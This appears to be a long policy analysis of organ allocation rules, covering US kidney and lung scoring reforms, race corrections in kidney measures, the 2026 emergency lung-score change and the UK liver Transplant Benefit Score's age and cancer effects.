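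The committee's chair called hot lists a workaround that centers had made to serve their own patients better. OPOs had workarounds too, because some centers took longer to review offers, and the chair thought the centers' and OPOs' workarounds together made out-of-sequence allocation worse. One member, whose program gets 70 to 80 percent of its kidney transplants from open offers, warned against requiring every offer to go through the computer. In his experience, a coordinator may reject a kidney on screen that a surgeon would accept over the phone. But if the OPO phones only the surgeons it knows, patients at other centers lose the chance to get that kidney.

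In January 2026 a working group presented three draft proposals to the OPTN's Board: a faster pathway for difficult kidneys, a definition of an offer, and better checks on compliance. According to the OPTN (2026) summary, a valid offer would go through the network's computer, name a donor and a patient, and carry a time stamp. The Board also discussed letting several centers evaluate a kidney at the same time once it enters the faster pathway, with the kidney going to the highest-ranked patient whose center accepts it.

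New York's OPO was already doing something similar. Workers there told the *Times* that, after five hours, they asked favored hospitals to name the highest-ranked patient for whom they would take the kidney, then gave it to the highest-ranked patient named. The proposal would be as fast but include every eligible center. It would also remove much of the reason for open offers, because most of the delay comes from asking centers one after another.

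*Fixing a Mismatch* suggests a different rule that would offer kidneys from older donors to nearby older patients from the start. Many surgeons already prefer to use these kidneys this way, so some of what now counts as deviation would follow the rule. Younger patients would have less access to these kidneys, but the OPTN would have to defend that choice in public before any particular kidney was at stake.

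OPOs could also game a faster pathway. If six hours without an acceptance frees an OPO from the usual procedure, it could benefit from making offers slowly at first. The OPO reports when the donor's blood supply stopped and when a center accepted, and the OPTN's data committee worried that auditors could not reliably reconstruct how long a kidney had been waiting when the OPO first went out of sequence. The kidney committee replied that the computer already logs every electronic offer. Phone calls leave no such record, so the time limit will be hard to enforce unless the offers that count toward it go through the computer.

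## How the United States chose the values in its kidney and lung formulas

Defenders of fixed rules want people to argue over the values in an allocation policy before any particular organ is at stake. The OPTN has tried this on a large scale with the kidney rules that took effect in December 2014 and the lung score it introduced in March 2023. In both cases it published its plans, used simulations to predict their effects and asked outsiders for their views. If public participation can make a rule's value choices legitimate, it should have done so in these two cases.

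### A decade of argument about kidneys

The fullest account of the kidney reform is *Voices in the Code* (2022) by David Robinson, who studies how institutions govern software. It draws on interviews with participants and thousands of pages of documents. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) reports that the old rules often gave a young donor's kidney to an older patient who had few years left, and an old donor's kidney to a young patient who would later need another. The OPTN's contractor began rewriting the rules in 2003.

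The first proposal was to give each kidney to the patient who would gain the most years of life from it. Many doctors liked this idea because it treated a year of one person's life as equal to a year of anyone else's. But young people usually have more years to gain, so they would nearly always come first.

In a talk at Data & Society, a research institute, Robinson describes a public meeting about this plan in a Dallas hotel in February 2007. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer, was the first speaker who was neither a medical doctor nor a PhD. He had an inherited disease that slowly destroys the kidneys. He argued that the plan could penalize him for taking good care of himself, because he would be older by the time he needed a transplant. His daughters had inherited the disease and would face the same penalty.

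Simulations showed that the proposal would have tripled the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties and cut the share going to people over 50 by about half. Robinson also objects, in Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, that a plan favoring the healthiest patients would penalize people for having lacked medical care. Kidney failure is three or four times as common among Black Americans as among white Americans, partly because of poorer access to that care. The committees dropped the proposal.

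The next plan, known as 20/80, would have reserved the best 20 percent of kidneys for the 20 percent of patients expected to live longest, and given the other 80 percent to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. It would have given older patients a better chance than the first plan, but the federal government argued that it broke the law against age discrimination because it used age so explicitly.

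The version that took effect in 2014 kept the first half of that plan and dropped the second. The best 20 percent of kidneys on the KDPI scale go first to the patients with the longest expected survival, and waiting time largely decides who gets the rest. The survival estimate uses the patient's age, years on dialysis, diabetes status and any earlier transplant. Age therefore still counts, but it is less conspicuous as one input to a prediction than in a rule about 15-year gaps. Older patients lose much less than they would have under the first plan, because the preference for longer survival covers only a fifth of kidneys. Still, it is a little uncomfortable that the rule became acceptable partly because its use of age was harder to see.

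Robinson admires the result as "a mutually tolerable compromise" that gave nobody exactly what they wanted. Public argument clearly changed the outcome, because the plan that maximized years of life had a respectable principle behind it and strong support among doctors. Simulations probably mattered as much as the meetings, because without them Grawe's complaint could have sounded like one man's bad luck.

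### What the kidney reform changed and what it missed

Under the new rules, waiting time also started at dialysis instead of at listing. Many patients with poor access to care moved up the list as a result, and Robinson reports that the racial gap in the monthly chance of a transplant narrowed greatly.

In 2014 the OPTN also began to allow patients with type B blood to receive kidneys from compatible donors with a subtype of type A. According to He and colleagues, 18 to 20 percent of Black Americans have type B blood, about twice the share among people of European ancestry. Both changes helped groups that had been at a disadvantage, without including race in the formula.

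But the reformers had hardly discussed geography. The old system offered most kidneys first within the donor's own zone, and median waits in some groups of states were more than twice as long as in others. A separate group had analyzed factors that should not affect a patient's chance of a transplant, such as education and ethnicity, and found that the patient's zone made the largest difference.

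In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung transplant, sued because lungs from nearby New Jersey could go to less urgent patients there before being offered to her. Within days, the lawsuit led the OPTN to drop the zones for lungs, and the OPTN dropped them for kidneys in 2021. Robinson concludes that a debate about an algorithm directs attention to some moral questions and away from others. For ten years people had argued about how to balance benefit against fairness, while the zone boundaries affected patients' chances at least as much as that balance did.

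People can take part in a debate without having much influence over what it covers. The zones were public, but that wasn't enough to get people to discuss them. Robinson says nobody had the political will to reconsider the borders, and Stanford HAI reports that many centers wanted to keep things as they were.

### Turning lung priorities into points

After the Holman case, lung allocation still used distance bands. A patient just inside a band came before a patient just outside it, no matter how much sicker the second patient was. Under continuous distribution, which the OPTN first adopted for lungs, each patient gets a single score that adds up points for every factor, including distance. A small difference in distance makes only a small difference to the score.

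OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation* describes how the lung committee decided how much weight to give each factor. Analysts first worked out the weights implied by the existing rules. Distance accounted for 81 percent and medical urgency for only 7 percent, although nobody had ever proposed those numbers. In 2020, the committee and the wider transplant community then compared the factors with one another in ranking exercises, and a program turned their answers into percentages. The table shows the results next to the weights in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025). The first three columns leave out some smaller factors.

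| Factor | Old rules, implied | Community, 2020 | Committee, October 2020 | Score from 2023 | Score from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over one year without a transplant) | 7% | 17.9% | 28.5% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 3% | 19.4% | 12.9% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Hard to match (blood type, antibodies, height) | – | 17.8% | 17.5% | 15% | 14.2% |
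| Under 18 | – | 22.3% | 31.6% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Earlier living donation | – | – | – | 5% | 4.7% |
| Distance | 81% | 9.8% | 6.3% | 10% | 15% |

The ranking exercises informed the final weights, but the weights match neither exercise. Survival after transplant got almost twice the weight that the committee had given it in its exercise, and more than the community had given it. One reason is that the committee also worked backward from results. It could, for example, have a program search for the weights that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list without more travel or a wider gap between blood types. This is sensible because few people know whether they want urgency to count for 18 or 28 percent, but many have a view on how many deaths they would accept.

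The weights are only half of the value judgment. Each factor also has a curve that turns a patient's condition into points. For adults, the urgency points under the 2023 score were:

Urgency points = 25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

Here d is the number of days the patient can expect to live during the next year without a transplant. A patient certain to survive the year gets 0 points, and one about to die gets 25. A patient expected to live for half the year gets only 4.2, and one expected to live for a quarter of it gets 10.6. Most of the points therefore go to people very close to death. Points for survival after a transplant rise in a straight line, so each expected day counts equally. Both factors carry the same weight, so the percentages alone don't show this difference.

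### How a change of weight reverses the order

Suppose a type B donor's lungs become available and two patients differ only in their distance from the donor and their blood type. The first is 100 nautical miles away and has type AB blood. People with type AB can accept lungs from any blood type, so she gets no points for blood type. The second is 1,000 nautical miles away and has type B blood, which is harder to match and earns 2.24 points. The table leaves out the points that are the same for both.

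| Rule | Patient | Distance points | Blood type points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 score, distance worth 10% | Near | 8.84 | 0 | 8.84 |
| | Far | 7.18 | 2.24 | **9.42** |
| Distance worth 15%, same curves | Near | 13.26 | 0 | **13.26** |
| | Far | 10.77 | 2.11 | 12.88 |
| Distance worth 15%, new curve | Near | 13.20 | 0 | **13.20** |
| | Far | 3.75 | 2.11 | 5.86 |

Under the 2023 score, the distant patient ranks first. If distance counted for 15 percent of the score instead of 10, and the other weights shrank in proportion, the nearby patient would rank first.

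The last two rows show the rule that took effect in May 2026, which raised the weight to 15 percent and replaced the distance curves with one that falls steeply between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles. The new curve has a much larger effect than the new weight. Under the old rule, the second patient lost 1.66 points for being 900 miles further away. The higher weight alone would have raised that loss to 2.49 points, and adding the new curve raises it to 9.45.

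Comparing those points with urgency shows how large they are. Suppose the two patients had the same blood type and the nearby one was certain to survive the coming year. Under the 2023 score, the distant patient would tie if she could expect to live about eight and a half months of that year. Under the 2026 score, she would tie only if she could expect to live a little over three months of it. A summary that mentions only a change from 10 to 15 percent gives patients little idea of how much weight the decision gave to a distance of 900 miles.

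### The correction for blood type O

As with hearts, type O patients can accept only type O lungs, but those lungs can go to patients of any blood type. The old rules favored patients with exactly the donor's blood type, which partly protected type O patients. The 2023 score replaced that preference with points, and type O patients did not get enough of them. The OPTN changed the points on September 27, 2023, less than seven months after the score took effect, whereas correcting MELD for women took 15 years.

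The OPTN moved quickly partly because a score with separate weights is easy to adjust. It could raise the points for one blood type without redesigning the system. Early results were also good overall. HCPLive's *Lung Transplant Waitlist Outcomes Improved After 2023 Allocation System Change* reports that patients on the waiting list did better after the change, especially the sickest.

The correction seems to have been incomplete. According to OPTN (2025), type O patients' access to transplants was still a concern in October 2025, when the lung committee met to plan further help for them. The Board decided that another problem had to be addressed first.

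### The emergency change to the lung score

HRSA had found that organ procurement organizations (OPOs) skipped more lung patients after the 2023 score took effect. The first 25 patients on a typical match run now came from about 15 centers, up from about 8 before the change, so an OPO had more centers to deal with. According to HRSA, this complexity tempted OPOs to depart from the list, and giving distance more weight would reduce it.

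The lung committee was not convinced and opposed any change expected to cause more deaths. OPTN (2025) minutes from October 30 record early simulations in which more weight on distance would probably increase deaths on the waiting list and make access worse for type O patients. One member pointed out that OPOs usually stopped following the list within the first 25 patients, before they had contacted many centers. A HRSA representative suggested that skipping might be a learned behavior. If so, OPOs might keep doing it even with a simpler list.

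The committee had already approved another remedy, better filters to screen out patients whose centers would never accept a particular donor's lungs, but the filters were still waiting for approval from the White House budget office. The committee proposed introducing the filters sooner, continuing the simulations and trying a short experiment with distance points. The Board asked for a policy proposal by November 20, a week after the committee's November 13 meeting (OPTN, 2025).

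On November 17, all 12 members who voted chose to leave the score alone and keep monitoring, according to OPTN (2025). Asked which option they would pick if the Board insisted, nine chose the 15 percent weight with the steep curve and three abstained. In the simulations, this option cut the number of centers near the top of the list from 16 to 14, a modest gain given that the number had roughly doubled since 2023. It also shortened the median journey by about 100 nautical miles. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance. The shortest patients, who already had the lowest transplant rates and are more often women, might do slightly worse.

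HRSA's argument deserves some weight, because a carefully balanced score does little for a patient if the OPO ignores the list. HRSA's representatives said that skipping had affected about 90 percent of waiting patients and exposed the OPTN to lawsuits. They also noted that the simulations relied on data from 2024, when OPOs placed about 15 percent of lungs out of sequence, so small predicted changes in deaths were uncertain.

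Three days later the Board approved the change by 30 votes to 2, as an emergency action that allowed public comment to come afterward. According to the OPTN minutes of that meeting, out-of-sequence lung allocation had already fallen almost to its level before the 2023 score. The new rule took effect on May 7, 2026, more than five months after the vote. Emergency procedures are for problems that cannot wait for consultation, and the OPTN could have held an ordinary comment period in that time.

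Meanwhile, patients had trouble finding out what was happening. In February 2026 the Lung Transplant Foundation and 17 other patient groups asked when the rule would take effect and whether there would be a comment period. It was also unclear who had made the decision. At the October meeting, a HRSA representative said the agency would not tell the committee which policy to make. But minutes of the OPTN's executive committee from February describe the change as a response to a HRSA directive (OPTN, 2026). A patient who wanted an explanation could have asked the Board, which had voted, or HRSA, which had pressed for action, and either could have said the other was responsible.

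When the comment period opened, lung program directors from California and Washington State asked the OPTN to revoke the rule. Their letter, submitted as a comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, cites an analysis in the journal *Chest*. The analysis found that West Coast centers already had access to about 30 percent fewer suitable donors than Midwest centers, after adjustment. It also found that the new rule would reduce access in every region and more than double the gap between the best and worst placed centers. RT Magazine reports that, in the same research, patients who are hard to match, such as those with type O blood, would lose more priority. The directors argue that this conflicts with the federal regulation, which limits how far a patient's location may affect priority.

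One commenter, Neeraj Sinha, who works for an OPTN member institution, first criticized the change and then partly reversed his position. He suggested that expert committees can talk themselves into poor decisions, and that more weight on distance might reduce the incentive to keep patients on the list until they are extremely ill. His point about distance is speculative, but outsiders need some way to overrule a committee of specialists. In this case, however, the Board gave little evidence for doing so.

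The comment period closed on July 3, 2026, according to the Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026). The change expires in May 2027 unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces it.

### The plan for other organs

The OPTN had intended to move every organ to continuous distribution, but so far only lungs have moved. Lynch (2025), in *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets*, explained that HRSA had paused the work mainly because the OPTN was short of money and had more urgent safety problems. Before resuming, the OPTN would have to submit a plan to deal with out-of-sequence lung allocation and another to monitor and limit the problem in the next organ, possibly the heart. At the November 2025 meeting, Board members discussed how the lung vote would affect restarting the other projects, including those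 for kidneys, hearts and livers.

In late November 2026, HRSA's list of OPTN news included no decision on the lung score and no decision to resume work on the other organs' scores. Kidney, heart and liver patients remain under the older systems, and several years of committee work on their replacements is on hold.

### Race in the measurement of kidney function

Some of the most important values in kidney allocation were in the data the formula used. Laboratories estimate kidney function with equations based on creatinine in the blood. Studies from the 1990s found higher creatinine in Black participants and attributed it to greater muscle mass, an explanation that rested on a stereotype as much as on evidence. HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* reports that the equations therefore gave Black patients an estimate about 16 to 18 percent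 higher than other patients with the same blood test result.

This put Black patients further back in line. A listed patient who has not started dialysis begins to collect waiting time only when estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. With a 16 percent increase in her estimate, a Black patient reached 20 only when the same test would have given anyone else 17.2. If her estimate was falling by three points a year, she began collecting waiting time about 11 months late. The allocation rules applied the same threshold to everyone, so reading them would not have revealed the unequal treatment.

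Two professional societies recommended an equation without race in 2021, and the OPTN required race-free estimates in 2022. In January 2023, the OPTN told centers to review the records of Black candidates and restore the waiting time those candidates had lost. HCPLive reports that a September 2026 study by Khazanchi and colleagues linked this policy to 5.3 more transplants for every 1,000 listings of Black candidates. The increase has since leveled off, which is to be expected from a one-time correction, as Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund points out.

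Garimella also stresses that other patients did not receive fewer transplants. That may be true of the totals, but each kidney can go to only one patient, so some people must have waited longer than they otherwise would have. They had been ahead only because of the faulty equation, which is a good reason for them to accept the loss. Unusually, the policy compensated the people a rule had harmed. When the OPTN corrected MELD, it did nothing for women who had already missed out on a liver.

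### Race in the rating of donor kidneys

The KDPI had a similar problem on the donor's side. Statisticians based it on transplants from 1995 to 2005, and it rated a kidney from a Black donor as worse than an otherwise identical one. It also gave worse ratings to kidneys from donors with hepatitis C, which doctors can now cure. The OPTN's Minority Affairs Committee argued that race is a poor stand-in for genetic differences, and in October 2024 the OPTN removed both factors from the formula.

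He and colleagues compared the year before the change with the year after. The number of Black donors' kidneys in the best fifth of the scale rose from 300 to 711, and the number in the worst category fell from 1,519 to 770. Since the best kidneys go first to patients with the longest expected survival, the new ratings also changed who received priority for them. Centers used a larger share of Black donors' kidneys overall, but a smaller share within every category.

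| KDPI (higher is worse) | Black donors, before | Black donors, after | Other donors, before | Other donors, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 98.7% | 95.6% | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| 21–34% | 93.3% | 91.8% | 92.7% | 95.3% |
| 35–85% | 78.9% | 72.6% | 73.1% | 76.6% |
| 86–100% | 37.0% | 34.4% | 27.4% | 33.3% |
| All | 66.9% | 71.5% | 70.1% | 72.1% |

*Percentage of recovered kidneys that centers transplanted.*

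The researchers suggest that surgeons may still be less willing to use these kidneys because of the donor's race. The falls within categories are weak evidence for this, because relabeling alone could produce them. The kidneys that moved out of the worst category were probably its best, and they became some of the weakest in the next category. The average rate of use would then fall in both categories even if each kidney's chance of being used stayed the same.

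Before race was removed from the index, centers used kidneys from Black donors more often than others in the same category, perhaps because surgeons were already discounting the penalty. Afterward, in the large middle category, they used 72.6 percent of kidneys from Black donors and 76.6 percent of the others. The gap could reflect prejudice, habit or something the index leaves out, such as gene variants linked to kidney disease that are more common in people with West African ancestry. Whatever the cause, race can still influence a surgeon's decision to accept a kidney after it has been removed from the formula.

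The overall result is encouraging. Use of kidneys from Black donors rose by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for other donors, although out-of-sequence allocation was also falling that year and may have affected the figures. Use of kidneys from donors with hepatitis C rose from 70.3 to 72.5 percent, which may be due to chance. Surgeons were already using those kidneys about as often as any others, so the change to the formula reflected what they knew.

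### Who takes part, and how quickly errors are fixed

The OPTN's bylaws reserve at least a quarter of its Board's seats for transplant candidates, recipients, donors and their families, but holding a seat does not guarantee influence. AST, a society of transplant professionals, reported that eight Board members representing patients and donors had resigned, and said their departure raised serious concerns about how inclusive the current reforms were.

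The people who speak at meetings also differ from many of the people the rules affect. Grawe knew years in advance that he would need a kidney, understood the proposal and could spend a day in Dallas. People whose doctors never refer them, or whom centers decline to list, have no reason to follow a debate about how to rank the list. The public debate therefore tends to favor fairness among patients already on the list.

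Even well-informed people struggle to follow such rules. Robinson had the documents, but said a few minutes with someone who knew the system changed his understanding of it. Technical problems can also hinder participation. According to OPTN minutes from June, a fault on the comment page kept readers from seeing new comments on the lung change for about two weeks in 2026. HRSA had it corrected promptly after a Board member complained. At the same meeting, a member asked for a public dashboard showing out-of-sequence allocation for each organ. It wasn't ready, so patients could not easily check whether the emergency change was doing what the Board had promised.

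Some of the quickest corrections owed little to public debate. A lawsuit changed the lung zones in days, after a decade of discussion had failed to change the kidney zones. The first type O correction took a few months because the new score was easy to adjust. Once laboratories had adopted the race term in kidney function, nobody had to defend it again, and it lasted about two decades. Unlike the race term, the emergency lung rule has an expiry date. By May 2027 the Board must either justify the rule in light of the comments and the death rates or let it lapse.

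## The United Kingdom's liver formula and its age effect

In March 2018 the United Kingdom began to allocate livers with a formula that predicts how much each patient would gain from a transplant. Fewer people died on the waiting list at first, but many younger adults waited longer, and patients who thought they ranked too low could not appeal. A patient group had warned in 2015 that the formula would undervalue younger adults. In 2025 it still favored older patients, and a formal review recommended changing it. By contrast, when the new American lung score put type O patients at a disadvantage, the OPTN adjusted it within months.

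### How the Transplant Benefit Score works

Before 2018, the local transplant center chose who received each liver, largely by need. Doctors measured need with UKELD, a score based on blood tests and similar to MELD. In November 2013, a working group began comparing other systems, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). The group was looking for the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins the list.

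The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes three possible goals for an allocation system. If the goal is need, the sickest patient comes first. If it is utility, the patient likely to live longest after a transplant comes first. If it is benefit, priority goes to the patient whose life a transplant would extend the most. The working group recommended benefit in 2014.

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024) describes how statisticians built one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They tested the models by simulating who would have received livers under each one alone and under the two combined, using patients whose records had not been used to build them. They judged the combination best.

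When a liver becomes available, the computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each suitable patient:

Score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

Each prediction starts from a survival curve for a reference patient and adjusts it:

S(t) = S₀(t)^exp(r)

S₀(t) is the share of reference patients still alive after t days, and r is the sum of the patient's characteristics, each multiplied by a fixed weight. If 80 percent of reference patients survive a year and a patient's characteristics double her risk, exp(r) is 2 and her chance of surviving the year is 0.8², or 64 percent. The computer adds up her chances of being alive on each day until day 1,825, the end of the fifth year, to get her expected days alive.

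The highest possible score is therefore 1,825, for a patient who would die at once without the liver and is certain to live five years with it. Narayanan and colleagues count 28 variables in the calculation. Some describe the donor, so a patient's score changes with each liver offered.

The score does not decide every case. Patients in immediate danger come first, along with some children and people who need several organs. The scheme then randomly sets aside about one in ten of the remaining livers for patients with conditions such as severe itching, and ranks those patients by waiting time.

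### Why a five-year limit favors older patients

In 2024, researchers in Edinburgh examined how age affects the score. They took the ages and blood test results of 1,808 patients whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit had assessed between 2002 and 2023, added representative synthetic data, and calculated the formula's predictions.

| Median | Aged 60 and over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
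| Predicted survival without a transplant | 263 days | 861 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

The two groups were equally ill by their blood tests, yet the older patients scored nearly twice as high. The medians differ by 624 days, and 598 of those days come from predicted survival without a transplant. Predicted survival after a transplant hardly matters because, as Narayanan and colleagues point out, about 85 percent of recipients live at least five years, so nearly everyone gets similar credit for it. The designers wanted to combine need with utility, but their score mostly measures need.

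A gap this large in scores can greatly affect who is offered a liver. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which covers the scheme up to September 2025, reports a median score at offer of 1,160 in the latest year for patients with chronic liver disease. Three-quarters of the younger patients in the Edinburgh model scored below 1,095. Many of them would have needed a UKELD above 60 to reach a score that usually brings an offer, while some older patients could reach it with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list.

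Younger people tend to survive longer with the same degree of liver disease. This is a good reason to treat an older patient first if the aim is to prevent deaths on the waiting list. But a benefit score is supposed to weigh this against the decades a younger patient could gain, and the five-year limit leaves those out.

Two invented patients, one older and one younger, illustrate this. Their survival times without a transplant match the Edinburgh medians. The example assumes that with a transplant, the older patient would live 12 years and the younger 30.

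| Years counted | Older patient's gain | Younger patient's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | **1,562 days** | 964 days |
| 10 | **3,387 days** | 2,789 days |
| 15 | 4,117 days | **4,614 days** |
| No limit | 4,117 days | **10,089 days** |

The older patient ranks first until the formula's limit reaches about 13.6 years. Extending the limit to ten years would change nothing in this example, because both patients would still be alive then. Real patients die at different ages, so the order would change more gradually. But the limit would probably have to be much longer than five years to make a large difference.

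Counting whole lifetimes would create the opposite problem, because older patients would nearly always rank behind younger ones, as they would have under the first American kidney plan, which the OPTN dropped. The designers chose the five-year limit because they had data for that period and not for a longer one, though someone could defend it on the ground that everybody has an equal claim to the next five years. In its *National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHS Blood and Transplant tells the public that it expects the scheme to increase the life-years gained from transplants, but does not mention a limit.

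The prediction of survival without a transplant may also be inaccurate. The Edinburgh researchers warned of biases in the waiting-list data. For example, if doctors used to give livers quickly to young patients who were getting worse, the young patients left on the list would have been the more stable ones. A model built on their records could then underestimate young patients' risk of dying without a transplant, unless the statisticians fully corrected for this.

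### The warning and the patient who found no appeal

The patient group that commented on the plan in 2015 identified this problem. Narayanan and colleagues quote its comment that the limit "underestimates the gain in life years" for younger patients. The group also pointed out that children and small adults had priority for some livers, while other young adults would have to compete with everyone else. The designers kept the limit when the scheme began in 2018 and when they revised the formula in 2022. Narayanan and colleagues could not establish why, and suggest that the designers may not have realized how large the effect was.

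In November 2023 the *Financial Times* reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions who needed a liver. According to Narayanan and colleagues' account of the article, she learned by accident that a score would determine her priority. Her liver doctors did not know even the basics of how it worked. When she asked the National Health Service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She also found that no doctor could override the score and she could not appeal against it.

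Meredith eventually got an answer from a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who had studied the formula's faults. Anyone can use the calculator to see how changing only a patient's age affects the score, without understanding the regression behind it. The formula was therefore easier to explain than the staff had suggested. Her doctors could not answer for the score because they had neither designed the formula nor learned how it worked. Critics of fixed rules describe this situation.

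Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, "no matter how ill". He probably overstated this, because a minority of the younger patients in the Edinburgh model reached scores at which centers receive offers. Trivedi also said that patients found the age effect especially unfair because younger people are more often born with liver disease or develop it in childhood, while older people's disease more often results from drinking or other habits. A formula that penalized drinkers would bring back judgments about character like those of the Seattle committee, but people can object to the age effect without wanting such a penalty.

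The allocation policy in force since October 2025 mentions "mechanisms" for exceptional cases that the guidelines fail to cover. If these mechanisms could help a patient in Meredith's position, neither she nor her doctors seem to have known this. The national appeals panel could not have changed her rank, because for ordinary patients it decides only whether they can join the list.

### When cancer appeared to prolong life

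The formula had a second fault, which affected patients with liver cancer. If two patients differed only in that one had cancer, the formula predicted that the one with cancer would live longer without a transplant, so that patient appeared to need the liver less.

The designers had used separate models for patients with and without cancer, built from different records. Perhaps the cancer patients in the records were healthier in other ways. Each model could then fit its own data fairly well, but comparing their predictions could still produce an absurd result. Narayanan and colleagues describe a similar error in an American model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Those patients had done well because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, so using the model to decide who needed intensive care would have removed the treatment that had protected them.

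Anyone could read the weights in the British models, but to find the mistake, researchers had to run patients through both models and compare the results. Publishing a formula is therefore not always enough to expose its faults, especially if nobody tests it on realistic cases.

In the scheme's first three years, cancer patients made up about 19 percent of new adult listings but received about 5 percent of the score-based offers of livers that surgeons later transplanted. NHSBT identified the problem through its monitoring and updated the models in October 2022. Cancer patients' share of offers was 8 to 9 percent over the next two years, but it had already reached 8 percent in the six months before the update, so the new models may not account for the whole increase.

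Supporters of the score replied to the criticism in *The Lancet*. According to a reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' article, Raj and colleagues argued that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant, because the cancer returns. They also stressed that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. In another letter, Qu and Schmelzle pointed out that MELD, which the critics had suggested as an alternative, also has problems with cancer patients.

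The point about stable livers may explain how the pattern got into the data. The point about recurrence is a reason to predict shorter survival after a transplant, but the fault was in the prediction of survival without one. The argument about deaths is the strongest of the three, and it also applies to the age effect.

### What happened to deaths on the waiting list

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* found a statistically significant fall in deaths in the scheme's first two years. Survival from listing also improved, and survival after a transplant did not worsen.

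According to NHSBT's monitoring report, 11 percent of the adults who joined the list in the year to March 2017 died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. The figure was 6 percent in the scheme's first year, 12 percent in the first year of the pandemic and 8 percent for those who joined in the year to March 2024. Within two years of joining, the figure was 12 to 14 percent before the scheme, 9 percent at the start and 12 percent for patients listed in 2022–23, so the improvement over two years has mostly gone.

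The formula may still be doing better than these later figures suggest, because surgeons have had fewer livers to transplant. They performed 1,017 transplants from deceased donors in the year before the scheme and 879 in the year to March 2025. But Britain began sharing livers nationally when it adopted the score. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing, or better prediction of who will die soon, explains the early success. Either could have reduced deaths without a benefit score.

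The monitoring report also gives quarterly results by age. Adding up the quarters shows which patients received a transplant within a year of joining the list. The table leaves out patients who joined in the first year of the pandemic.

| Age at listing | Listed 2014–17, before the scheme | Listed 2018–20 | Listed 2021–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–24 | 61% | 75% | 52% |
| 25–39 | 63% | 64% | 49% |
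| 40–49 | 69% | 57% | 50% |
| 50–59 | 67% | 72% | 60% |
| 60 and over | 69% | 80% | 70% |
| All adults | 67% | 72% | 60% |

*Each year runs from March 20. The youngest group had only 84 to 125 patients in each period.*

In the scheme's first two years, the chance of a prompt transplant rose by 11 percentage points for patients aged 60 and over and fell by 12 for those in their forties. It changed little for patients aged 25 to 39. After the pandemic, when livers were scarcer, the chance was lower than before the scheme for every group except the oldest. The gap between patients aged 25 to 39 and those 60 and over had grown from 6 points before the scheme to 20.

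The same data contain the best defense of the scheme. Before it began, about 14 percent of patients aged 60 and over died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of listing, compared with 6 percent of those aged 25 to 39. For patients listed from 2021 to 2024, the figures were about 9 and 8 percent. The increase among younger patients could be due to chance, but the fall among older patients is large. The scheme moved livers toward the patients who had been dying at the highest rate, until the risks were nearly equal.

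Whether that is fair depends on what the scheme should equalize. The old arrangement neglected older patients, and the new one corrected this, if each death on the list counts the same. But if the years lost count, a death at 30 is worse than one at 65, and the scheme now gives too little weight to preventing it. Mortality figures also count patients who survive as successes, however much they lost by waiting. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response from seven patient organizations, a person who had a transplant at 39 describes waiting more than three years, too ill by the second year to work or do much besides nap. Another, who had a transplant at 27, had secretly made plans for suicide.

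### Livers that centers allocate themselves

The score covers only livers from donors who died after a brain injury. When a donor dies because the heart has stopped, the older system still applies. NHSBT offers the liver to the center in whose zone the donor died, and the center may give it to any patient on its list. If that center declines, NHSBT offers it to a linked center and then to others that accept such livers. These livers are about twice as likely to fail, according to the allocation policy, so doctors have medical reasons to match them to patients carefully.

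The share of livers that centers allocate has grown quickly. In the year before the scheme, centers allocated 190 of the 830 livers that went to adults outside the most urgent category, or 23 percent. In the year to March 2025 they allocated 310 of 725, or 43 percent, and in the next six months 48 percent. The share grew because fewer livers came from donors with brain injuries and surgeons learned to use more livers from other donors. Doctors now choose the recipient for almost half of these transplants, although the 2018 reform was meant to replace local choice with a national ranking.

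Doctors could use this freedom to help patients whom the formula ranks too low, and they seem to have done so for cancer patients. In the scheme's first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, NHSBT used the score to make cancer patients 131 offers of livers that surgeons went on to transplant, and centers did not accept all of these offers. Yet 278 of the cancer patients listed in the first two years had a transplant within a year. Most of their livers must have come by other routes, and the most likely is centers' own choices. A fault nearly shut cancer patients out of the national ranking at first, but it had little effect on their overall chances of a transplant. Of those listed in the first year, 80 percent had a transplant within a year, compared with 74 percent before the scheme.

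Centers did not offset the age effect in the same way. The figures in the age table include livers of both kinds, and the gap between younger and older patients widened even as centers gained control of more livers. Without that discretion the gap might have been wider still. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in people in their twenties or thirties. Its *NLOS* calls the livers that centers control "a lifeline" for some of the charity's members. But these livers did not reach enough younger adults to restore their earlier chances.

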